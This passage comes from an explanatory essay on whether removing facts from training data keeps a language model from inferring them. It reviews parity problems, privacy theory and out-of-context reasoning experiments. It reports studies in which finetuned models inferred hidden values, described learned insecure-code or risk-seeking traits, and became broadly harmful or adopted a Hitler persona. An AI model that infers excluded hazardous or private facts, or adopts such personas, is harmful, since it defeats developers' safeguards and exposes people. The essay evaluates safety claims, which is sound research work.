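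That figure is an average. In about one in six runs of 78 flips, there will be 19 tails or fewer, and the evidence will favour the wrong coin. The number of flips needed also depends on the starting odds. A reader who starts at 99 to 1 against 0.7 needs about 241 flips on average to reach 9 to 1 in its favour, which is still very little text compared with a pretraining corpus.

The calculation assumes that every record reports a different flip. Seventy-eight copies of one report provide no more evidence than the original, and text is often copied between web pages. Records can also be related less obviously, as when several journalists rely on the same source. In either case, a reader who counts documents will overestimate how strongly the data support the fact.

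### What the data determine and what a learner can extract

Data can determine a fact that nobody has a practical way to find. Parity problems show the difference clearly. Their unknowns are each 0 or 1, and their sums are taken modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. For example:

X1 + X2 = 1
X2 + X3 = 0
X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves X3 = 0. The second equation then gives X2 = 0, and the first gives X1 = 1. No single equation gives the value of any unknown, but together they determine all three. This method, called Gaussian elimination, works quickly even for thousands of unknowns.

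Elimination fails if some of the equations are wrong. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the noisy problem as one in which each equation is independently false with some fixed probability below one half, and the solver isn't told which ones are false. Elimination adds and subtracts equations, which combines their errors. If each equation has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of two is wrong 18% of the time. The sum of twenty is wrong 49.4% of the time, so it is almost useless.

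With 100 unknowns and 10% errors, a few hundred random equations are still enough to single out the right answer, because it will violate about a tenth of them while every other candidate almost certainly violates far more. But there are 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30, which is too many to check.

Cleverer methods exist, but none is fast enough for large cases. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) considers *n* unknowns with an error rate of only about 1/√*n*, which is 1% for 10,000 unknowns. Even at that low error rate, the best known algorithms are far from polynomial time, meaning their running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible, but researchers assume it is and derive other results from that assumption. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*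 (2026), for example, uses it to show that another learning problem is hard.

Some parity problems are easy even with noise. If a solver knows that exactly three of the 100 unknowns equal 1, there are only 161,700 candidates, and a laptop can check them all in moments. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) discusses this sparse version, in which only *k* of the *n* unknowns equal 1. The best known algorithm is faster than trying every combination, but it still takes about *n*^(*ck*) steps for some *c* below 1, which grows very quickly with *k*.

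A developer could therefore argue that an excluded fact is safe because nobody can feasibly extract it, even though the data determine it. Cryptography relies on this kind of argument. People routinely publish encryption keys, even though a published key typically determines the matching private key, because cryptographers design the private key to be hard to compute. But nobody designed the links between Mira, her thirtieth birthday and a bridge to be hard to follow, and most links between facts about people, places and substances are similarly short. Where the argument does apply, it supports premises (4) and (5), which concern what a model can do, but not premise (3).

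### What independence from the excluded text guarantees

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of the claim that a model's weights contain no information about a text it never trained on. The paper also explains why this result guarantees less than it appears to.

Rosati and colleagues measure information by mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. They treat the safe dataset and the harmful dataset as independent random draws. A filter removes some fraction of the harmful dataset before training. If it removes all of it, the weights depend only on the safe dataset, the starting weights and the random choices made in training. The researchers assume all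 of these are independent of the harmful dataset, so the mutual information between the weights and the harmful dataset is zero.

They warn that this quantity doesn't measure all knowledge of the harmful task, because safe data can support the task even when independent of the particular harmful examples drawn. Suppose a developer excludes a file of 100 flips of the coin and trains on a separate file of 1,000 flips. If the coin's bias is fixed, the two files are independent, so the weights contain no information about which excluded flips came up heads, and the mutual information is zero. Yet the 1,000 remaining flips are ample evidence that the bias is 0.7 and not 0.8, which may be what the developer wanted to hide.

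Mira's case shows a different limit, because the independence assumption fails. If we treat her birth year as uncertain, both the deleted sentence and the two remaining documents depend on it. If she had been born in 1986, the deleted sentence would have given a different year, and the profile and transport article together would have implied a different year too. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the weights may contain information about the deleted sentence even though the model never trained on it. Assuming independence here would mean assuming that there are no supporting facts, which is what the developer needs to show.

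Privacy researchers had already found a similar limit. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, imagine that a woman's exact height is secret and a database gives the average heights of women of various nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. This works even if Gross's record was never in the database.

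Dwork and Naor proved that for any database that tells its users something useful, some piece of outside information is harmless alone but reveals a secret when combined with the database. They concede that their proof uses a single, arguably contrived adversary, so it doesn't show that such leaks are common.

They responded by recommending a weaker guarantee called differential privacy, under which adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a small factor. A harmful disclosure can still happen, but the person's own record will not be the cause. An exclusion proof supports a similar claim that the model did not learn a fact from the deleted text, even if it can state that fact.

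### Assessing premise (3)

Premise (3) also covers anything supplied when someone uses the model, so it is plainly false without some limit on what users may supply. A user could paste in the fact itself, and even a harmless-looking prompt can act like the remark about Terry Gross. A developer therefore has to say which uses the premise covers. Giving the model a search engine, for example, in effect adds much of the web to the remaining data.

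Even with a strict limit, the premise is much easier to refute than to establish. One derivation refutes it, and the profile and the transport article together provide one for Mira. To establish it, a developer would have to show that no derivation exists and that the scattered evidence doesn't support a good guess. This can be intractable even in a database, where every fact is in a labelled column. It is harder in ordinary text, because text has no such columns and nobody has a complete list of the rules by which one sentence supports another.

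Manual checking soon becomes impractical as well. Suppose 40 records name Mira, each mentions ten other people, places or events, and each of those appears in 100 further records. A reviewer who follows every link once has up to 40,000 records to read, and following the links in those records raises the total to as many as 40 million. Reading only the 40 records that name Mira might be enough for premise (2), but it would miss the transport article, which is only one link away from her.

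Excluding a fact from the training data most reliably leaves it undetermined when nothing else depends on it. If a computer generates a random 20-digit password and nobody uses it or writes about it, the rest of the world's text would be the same whatever the password was, so a model could not infer the password from that text. The invented facts in experiments can come close to this, because the experimenters decide what else the data contain. Most facts that developers want to exclude, however, have causes and consequences that other people write about.

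How people first discovered a scientific fact can indicate whether the remaining data determine it. If the discovery required a new measurement, and the developer has removed that measurement and everything that depends on it, the remaining data may well not determine the fact. If a researcher worked it out by combining published papers, and those papers are still in the data, the data determine the fact even if later statements of it are removed. For hazardous knowledge discovered this second way, a developer should presume that premise (3) is false.

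## Inferring a hidden value from many training examples

When the remaining data determine an excluded fact, a developer needs premise (4) to claim that the model doesn't know the fact. This premise is that the model does not infer it during training or when answering directly. In *Connecting the Dots*, the founding experiment on inference during training, Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on thousands of short documents that each gave a little evidence about some value, then asked the models for the value.

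"Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) uses the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning" for inferring a hidden value by combining evidence from many training documents. A hidden value is the unstated quantity, identity or rule used to generate the training examples. In the best known of the paper's five tasks, it is the real name of a city labeled "City 50337" in the documents.

The paper appeared in June 2024. Most of its results come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in versions dated from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers also finetuned a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four of the tasks, and Meta's Llama 3 on one. These models are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores show only what models of that period could do.

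### The set-up and the five tasks

Call the hidden value *z*. One random process, φ_T, turns *z* into training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, and another, φ_E, turns it into a set of test questions *Q*:

*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ ~ φ_T(*z*)  and  *Q* ~ φ_E(*z*),

where ~ means "drawn at random from". The researchers finetune the model on the documents and then ask it the questions. The prompt contains no training documents, and the model has to answer without written reasoning.

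The questions look quite different from the documents and require knowledge from pretraining. For example, a model trained only on distances and compass directions has to identify what people commonly eat in City 50337. Some questions ask directly for the hidden value. Treutlein and colleagues call these reflection questions and never finetuned a model on them.

| Task | What one training document gives | Hidden value | Training documents | Models finetuned |
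|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A rough distance or a compass direction between a coded city and another city | The city behind the code | 25,225 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4 |
| Functions | Usually one input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's formula | 96,000 | 10 GPT-3.5 |
| Coins | The result of one flip | The coin's chance of landing heads | 6,000 | 24 GPT-3.5, 8 GPT-4 |
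| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of a function with no name | The two functions in use | 6,000 | 20 GPT-3.5, 10 GPT-4 |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of each variable | 32,000 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4, 20 Llama 3 |

For most questions, the researchers used the shuffled-prompt baseline described earlier, which here is how often a model answers "Paris" when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they used the original model as the baseline, because it refuses less often when it only has to pick a letter.

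### Unknown cities

The five coded cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each one, Treutlein and colleagues picked 500 known cities and wrote five differently worded questions about the distance to each and five about the direction. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, because a model that learned that City 50337 is 20 km from Versailles would hardly need to combine that fact with others to locate it. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, gave about half the distances in miles, and rounded every distance to the nearest hundred. This kept the model from matching a distance to one it had memorised in pretraining.

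The finetuned GPT-3.5 models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, not counting refusals. On the food question, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. The wrong options came from nearby countries, so for Paris a model had to choose boeuf bourguignon over dishes such as beef Wellington and a German butter cake. To do this, it had to infer the country from the code and the dish from the country without writing out any intermediate steps.

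Every prompt, in training and in testing, began with a message explaining that a GPS company had given cities around the world code numbers, and that the model had access to the cities' real names. This made the task easier because it indicated what kind of answer to infer. A model trained on clues scattered through ordinary text would get no such hint.

The researchers also chose famous cities because they had found that the models were strongly biased towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Many of the facts that developers want to exclude are obscure, so the same bias could lead a model to infer a better-known but wrong answer.

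### Unnamed functions

In the functions task, a typical training document is a short Python program that applies a function with a name such as "rkadzu" to a number and prints the result. The names stand for 19 simple functions of whole numbers, including *x* + 14, 3*x*, the remainder after division by 2, and a test of whether *x* is at least 3. Inputs range from −99 to 98.

About half of the 96,000 documents were of this kind, giving each function roughly 13 examples per input. The other half covered only eight of the functions and combined them, for instance by applying one to the output of another.

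The models could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions but had difficulty with functions that multiply and then add. Results differed widely even between similar functions. The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not give the exact number. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two functions and suggest that it may partly be noise.

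The models could also invert the functions, giving an input that would produce a stated output. This was unexpected because earlier research had found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. The researchers suspect that inversion worked here because the functions were simple and the model had already learned to invert them during pretraining.

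The models were much worse at combining functions that they had seen only separately. They beat the baseline by 6% when they had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two outputs. They achieved this only after training on similar combinations of the other eight functions, because the task was otherwise too hard. This is the only test in the paper whose question type appeared in training. These models probably could not have worked out an excluded fact that follows only from two separately inferred values.

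The researchers ran the task again with 20 functions that add or subtract a constant, usually a three-digit number, because GPT-3.5 might have recognised familiar functions from the many examples of them in its pretraining data. The models still did well, even on *x* + 883, which is unlikely to be common in code.

### Coins, mixtures and parity

The coins task tests whether models can pool weak evidence like the coin flips in the previous section. Each model saw 1,500 flips of each of four coins. Two were fair, one was biased towards heads, and one was equally biased towards tails. For half of the models, the biased coins landed on their more likely side 70% of the time, and for the other half 80%. Distinguishing 70% from 80% with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips, so the models had far more evidence than they needed.

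GPT-3.5 usually learned the direction of a bias and could use it, for instance by betting more when a coin was likely to win. It could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, though GPT-4 could. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. The models trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly, so Treutlein and colleagues could sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models into the right group by comparing them. The weights therefore held information about the exact bias, but a user with only one of the 0.7 models would have got the wrong answer.

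The models may have answered 0.8 because they had learned an exaggerated bias. After training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they all predicted heads more than 90% of the time, and the researchers don't know why. The researchers rescored the answers using the biases the models had actually learned, but the results were inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the models learned the wrong number or reported it badly.

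In the first three tasks, each hidden value has a name, which the model could use as a label for storing what it learns. The mixture task gives no such name. For each model, the researchers picked two functions out of five. Each training document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two, without naming the function or mentioning that there were two.

The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when they had to pick the two functions from a list of all five, they did poorly, although still better than the baseline. They also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were. These results are the paper's clearest sign that a model can fit its training data very well and still be unable to identify what generated it.

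The parity task had eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Finetuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct values a probability of 80% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also use the variables in new ways, such as dividing one by 3 or printing one of two words depending on its value. Unlike the large, noisy parity problems described earlier, this one is easy for an ordinary program, which has only 256 possibilities to check.

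Some of the parity documents also contain enough information to work out a variable's value without any other document. Each document adds up four, five or six variables, and the same variable can occur more than once. In a sum such as A + A + B + B + C, the repeated terms always add up to an even number, so the whole sum is odd exactly when C is 1. If the researchers chose the lengths and variables with equal probability, about 18% of the five-variable documents reduce to a single variable like this, or about 6% of the whole set. Success on this task is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than success on the others that a model combines information across documents.

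### Putting the same examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without finetuning, placing up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt before each question. It did worse than the finetuned models on all five tasks. It essentially failed on locations, coins and parity, but beat the baseline on functions and mixtures.

Giving GPT-3.5 200 documents in its prompt instead of 10 made little or no difference, except on mixtures, where it made the results worse. With 200 parity examples in its prompt, the model could not even do the training task. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did better than GPT-3.5 on locations but worse than a finetuned model.

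The researchers conclude from this that the models probably learned the hidden values during finetuning. A model could in principle memorise the training documents during finetuning and infer the hidden value only when asked for it. But if it can't infer the value with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from memory in one forward pass.

This argument is reasonable for locations, coins and parity. It is weaker for functions and mixtures, where the model had some success inferring the hidden value from examples in the prompt, so it might also have done part of the inference when answering. In all five tasks, the finetuned models had also seen many more relevant examples, up to 32,000.

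The comparison also doesn't show that models generally infer things better from training than from prompts. The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate inference from training, did not try to improve the results from prompts, and did not allow written reasoning, which might have helped a good deal. They say they don't expect the result to hold in general.

More recent research suggests that other models share GPT-3.5's difficulty with prompts. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use new meanings defined in the prompt. Open models had trouble doing so even when their internal calculations encoded those meanings. On one of the tasks, even the best commercial reasoning models tested could not reliably use new patterns. The tasks were different, so these results don't show how a current model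 would do with 200 distances from an unknown city.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. A sentence in an appendix reverses this result for three of the tasks, apparently by mistake. On the locations task, some of the gain may have come from learning the training task better, since GPT-4's predicted distances were off by about 180 km on average, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so better learning of the training data can't explain its higher scores.

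The researchers suggest that this kind of inference may improve with scale, but comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is weak evidence for that. OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differ in design or how its finetuning service treats each of them. GPT-4 might also have inferred no more than GPT-3.5 and simply been better at answering questions about what it had inferred. The researchers attribute part of its advantage on coins to better general reasoning. The training settings put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen them by experimenting only on GPT-3.5.

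The two Llama 3 models allow a better-controlled comparison because they belong to one family and the researchers trained them in the same way. On the parity task, the model with 8 billion weights was better than the one with 70 billion at stating the variables' values, but the larger model was better at some tasks that used those values, such as choosing which of two words to print.

### How reliable the inferences were

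All of these results depended on how the researchers prompted the models. For coins, they tried many ways of asking for the exact bias and kept one that seemed to work slightly better. For mixtures, it helped to begin each question with text resembling a training document with the answers blanked out. On some parity questions, the finetuned models tended so strongly to answer 0 or 1 that they first needed a few worked examples with other variables. In the functions task, a name beginning with "py" could lead a model to print a technical description like the one Python gives of a function, instead of a definition.

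Treutlein and colleagues also report that performance was sensitive to prompts and often varied widely between training runs, especially for complex hidden values such as the mixtures. They judged that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in settings that matter for safety, where the reasoning required would be much more complex.

That judgement was fair in 2024, but a developer shouldn't rely on the same failures to show that a model doesn't know an excluded fact. A model may answer one phrasing of a question and not another, so a few failed questions are weak evidence that it hasn't inferred the answer. The coin experiment is another reason for caution, because the researchers found information in the weights that no single model's answer would have revealed.

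### Replications since 2024

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used low-rank finetuning, which trains a small add-on to the model. When they attached the add-on to every layer, the model showed almost no ability to infer the hidden values.

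The results were much better when Wang and colleagues attached it to a single layer. For the function 3*x* + 2, accuracy was high as long as the layer was in the early or early-middle part of the model. For Tokyo, the city they report on, the model had some success when the layer was near the middle. They think training only one layer probably keeps the model from fitting the training examples too narrowly.

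The replication therefore confirms that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but also shows that it is fragile. With the same kind of training data, whether the model made the inference depended on which part of it the researchers trained. It is hard to say which result is the better guide to pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's weights directly.

In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with pictures. They took 60 photographs of foods, animals and landmarks, gave each photograph a code such as "ar957", and cut each photograph into 4, 16 or 64 pieces. They finetuned vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on the separate pieces, each labelled with its photograph's code. They then tested whether a model could link the code to the whole photograph, or to the name of its subject, such as "pizza".

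A model's score was the average rank it gave the correct code among the 20 codes in a set, where 0 is the top rank and random ordering averages 9.5. With whole photographs, most models scored close to 0, and the worst score was below 3. But this test requires little more than matching a picture to pieces the model has already seen. Linking a code to a word is the better test of inference, because the model has to work out what the pieces show together.

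On that test, most models did better than chance when the pieces were large. With 64 pieces per photograph, all but two model families scored close to chance on foods and animals. Even when the correct code became more likely during training, the models rarely produced it when asked.

A single piece of a landmark can be enough to recognise it. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers removed the pieces that a model could already identify and trained it on the rest. The models did worse, but still clearly better than chance, so they must have combined some information from pieces that were uninformative on their own.

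The smallest models consistently failed to link codes to words, models with around 10 billion weights generally did best, and larger ones were not reliably better. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity and that large ones fit the individual pieces too closely. Together with the mixed result from Llama 3, this is a reason to doubt that larger models are automatically better at inferring hidden values. Treutlein and colleagues had asked for a careful test of this across many sizes of one family of text models, but no such study appears to have been published.

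### Whether this counts as reasoning

The researchers call these inferences reasoning, but some readers think that is the wrong word. GPT-3.5 could already discuss Paris before finetuning, so in their view finetuning only connected a new name to a concept the model already had.

Suppose that "City 50337" at first activates many city concepts very faintly. Each training document slightly strengthens the code's links to the concepts that help predict the right distance. After thousands of documents, the code strongly activates the concept of Paris. The model can then name the city, its country and its food, because it could already do that for Paris. No step in this process involves weighing the evidence and reaching a conclusion, just as no step does when a computer fits a straight line to a set of points.

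Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call a fuzzy hypothesis. They suggest that the model already represents the concept and that finetuning steers it towards that representation. GPT-3.5's failures fit this account fairly well, because a model choosing among its existing concepts would tend to choose prominent ones, such as Istanbul instead of Ankara, and would have trouble combining two newly learned functions.

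The mixture task fits less easily, because it has no name for the model to connect to anything. A sceptic can reply that the model might link the two functions to the format of the prompt, and that it did badly on this task anyway. Success with *x* + 883 isn't decisive either, since a model can represent a formula it has never seen, just as it can discuss a number it has never seen.

Evans, who supervised the original research, takes a middle position. He writes that in some of these cases, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) avoids most of the difficulty by describing the ability as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data. Huang and colleagues' broader definition would cover these inferences even if the sceptical view is right.

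If a model can state a fact that its developer excluded, it makes little difference to the developer what the process is called. The sceptical account is more useful for predicting which facts are at risk. If finetuning mainly connects names to existing concepts, a model should infer a fact more easily when the answer is a familiar item, such as a well-known city, a common chemical or a year of birth, than when it is a procedure with several unfamiliar steps. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction directly.

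### From finetuning to pretraining

All the experiments described so far in this section used special datasets in which thousands of similar documents bear on a few hidden values. A model that inferred an excluded fact during pretraining would have to do so from a handful of relevant documents among billions of irrelevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this could make the inference harder, but that the greater variety of pretraining data could make it easier.

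The second possibility has some support. They reworded their own training documents in many ways to keep the models from fitting one template. Zhou and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models linked codes to words better after training on quarters of a photograph than on the whole photograph. They think cutting up the photographs gave the models more varied examples.

There is no known test of this kind of inference on natural pretraining data. Evans's March 2026 reading list includes four papers on inferring hidden structure, all of which are finetuning studies.

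In the closest experiment, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small models from scratch on artificial data. Their paper, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used a flat map of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, taken from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). The pretraining data were statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", where each code stands for a city. The cities' coordinates never appeared, so a model could learn the map only by inferring it from the relations between cities.

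Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then finetuned each one on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each finetuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups, so a model needed a single map that covered both.

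By the end of pretraining, all 278 models predicted their training data about equally well, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 reached 0.30. Pretraining performance was a poor guide to which models would do well. Only two of those 15 were among the tenth of models that best fit the pretraining data.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers supplied the true coordinates to the models' internal calculations, and average accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Supplying scrambled coordinates had no such effect. The models could evidently do the task with a good enough map, but most had not inferred one.

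These models were tiny, and Yang and Park tested whether the models could use the map, not whether they could state a city's coordinates. Still, the spread in accuracy is a problem for establishing premise (4) by testing. A developer might find that a model can't produce an excluded fact, then train a second model on the same data with a different random seed. If large models vary as much as these small ones did, the first model's test result would be weak evidence about the second.

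## Inferring an unnamed person, trait or source from scattered clues

Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on distances from "City 50337", a made-up name for Paris. The model could already describe Paris, so the training only had to link the new name to a familiar city. Recognition of this kind, where clues pick out something the model already represents, differs from construction, where the model has to assemble something it has never represented, such as a procedure that no training document describes.

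Recognising a person the model already knows about usually takes less evidence than reconstructing a procedure it has never seen described. Suppose a model represents a million people, and each clue about an unnamed person fits one in twenty of them, independently of the other clues. On average, five clues will fit 1,000,000/20⁵, or about 0.3, wrong people, so they will usually leave only the right one. An undescribed procedure with ten steps and 100 options for each has 10²⁰ candidates, so it would take 16 clues of the same strength to leave fewer than one wrong candidate on average. Those clues would also have to cover all ten steps, because the model has no memory of the procedure to fill the gaps, whereas a model that recognises a person can use everything it learned about them in pretraining.

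A developer who wants to hide who writes an anonymous blog can remove the link between the blog and its author, but if the training data still describe both, a model can recover the link by recognising the author. If the developer wants to hide how to make a toxin and removes every description of the method, the model has nothing to recognise and would have to work out the method itself. Experiments on recognition are therefore poor evidence about whether a model can work out knowledge that was removed, though they are good evidence about whether it can recover hidden links. Some cases fall in between because the parts are familiar but the combination is new, as with the function *x* + 883.

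### Traits that the training data show but never name

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe behaviour they learned only from examples. In one of its experiments, models finetuned to make risky decisions called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked how they choose between two lotteries, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

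Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the tasks on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the model learned to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and in another, to write code with security flaws. The third was a word game in which the model had to get the other player to say a target word without saying it first or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked each model about its behaviour and measured the share of answers that showed awareness of it.

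| What the examples taught | Model | A test question, shortened | Answers showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82–85% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Define the word you want the user to say | 66–72% |
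| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Name a film with the word in its title | 56–68% |

The ranges cover two kinds of low-rank finetuning, one with a small add-on in a single layer and one with larger add-ons in every layer. The choice between them made little difference for gambles and code, but Wang and colleagues found that it largely determined whether Gemma 3 could infer a hidden city or function.

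Bozoukov and colleagues report no scores for the models before finetuning. This is a weakness, because a model that guesses between "risk" and "safety" will be right about half the time. They ran a check that partly makes up for this. They took the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied it to the questions about code, and vice versa. Only 10% to 22% of the answers then showed awareness, so a general willingness to admit to bad traits can't explain the high scores.

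The word game is harder to interpret because some of its questions contain the target word. One question lists ten words, including "ring", and asks the model to choose one. Another states that the user said "ring" and asks the model how it feels. Only questions like the one asking for a definition require the model to supply the word.

These are all cases of recognition, because pretraining data contain a lot about risk, insecure code and rings, and the examples only had to link one of these to the model's own behaviour. So even if a developer deletes every statement that a model is risk-seeking, the model may still be able to describe itself that way. But the results don't show that a model could work out the concept of risk from a list of gambles if pretraining had never covered it.

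In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. With no examples of their behaviour in the prompt, the harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models did. Training on risky choices might simply make a model more likely to produce the word "risk", but that kind of explanation fits this result less well. Still, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, calls this ability unreliable in models without such training, so a model may have a trait that it fails to describe.

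An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closer to construction. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute of an option should count. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. No pretraining document could have contained these weights, so the models must have learned them from the finetuning examples. But each weight is a single number for a familiar attribute, which is much simpler than an unfamiliar procedure.

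### Harmless facts that jointly identify a person

A model can also recognise a person from facts that would each pass review. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) studied broad changes in behaviour after training on narrow data. In one experiment, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it came from the 19th century.

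Another experiment is closer to the problem of an excluded fact. Berczi, Kim and colleagues explain in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that a model can adopt a historical figure's persona after finetuning on a few harmless questions and answers about that person. No single question and answer is enough to identify the person, and a developer who searched the data for the person's name would find nothing. The persona then affects the model's answers to unrelated questions about ethics and everyday life.

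Berczi and colleagues measured how many such facts a model needs to identify the person they describe. They put facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, without finetuning it. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions, which measures how acceptable its answers are, fell from about 92 to about 53. The experiment shows how few clues in a prompt can identify a famous person, but not how many training documents a model would need.

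Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method with 15 characters, ten historical people and five general types from a period. They gave the model up to 32 facts about a character in the prompt, and it adopted the character more often as the number of facts increased. They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. With a character's facts in the prompt, false claims the character would have believed (for Darwin, that light travels through an invisible "aether") scored as less false than false claims the character would have rejected.

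The researchers then replaced the facts with neutral ones, or with a mixture of facts about other characters, and neither replacement reproduced the difference. The mixture is the more informative control because its facts are also biographical but don't all fit one person. The effect evidently depends on the facts all fitting the same person.

This is recognition too, because harmless facts about Hitler's life don't contain his ideology, so the model must have learned the views behind its worse answers in pretraining. Sturgeon and colleagues also suggest that role-play mostly retrieves a character the model already has. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each historical character and found that this changed what the model said much more than what it treated as true. When challenged on claims it had made in character, the model defended false beliefs from the character's period only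 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that people of the period also accepted.

These experiments suggest that a developer who removes a famous person's name from some documents does little to hide that person's identity if the rest of the data describe them. They don't show that a model could infer the person's beliefs from a few details of daily life if those beliefs had been left out of pretraining.

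Clues that point to a vague group may have no such effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. The author expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, and asked both for ratings on nine political questions.

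The two models mostly gave similar answers. Both moved away from the original model, but in no clear political direction, since they supported both gun rights and abortion more strongly. They had also become less coherent, so some of the change may be noise. Millions of people with different politics share a favourite team, so it doesn't identify a particular person. But the study used only about a hundred examples and one model, so more or better data might still have produced the expected shift.

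### Identifying the source of new examples

In the experiments so far, the model could recognise things described in its pretraining data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested whether models can identify a source they know only from recent finetuning, using three invented chatbots. Pangolin, borrowed from Berglund and colleagues, always answers in German. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

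The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked by hand that none included an example of that chatbot's behaviour. They then put sample replies from one chatbot in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time. But it also gave that name 49% of the time with no sample replies, so part of its success came from an existing tendency to give that name.

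GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl. After replies full of words beginning with vowels, it named Axolotl less often than it had with no replies. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of identifying any of the three. The researchers considered whether the names Albatross and Axolotl might be harder to produce because they take more tokens, but this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

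A second experiment kept the sample replies out of the prompt as well, which makes it the better test of inferring an excluded fact. After training on the descriptions, each model went through seven more rounds of finetuning on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30% to 40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. No training document paired the name Axolotl with such a reply, so a model had to connect the replies to the earlier descriptions to identify their source.

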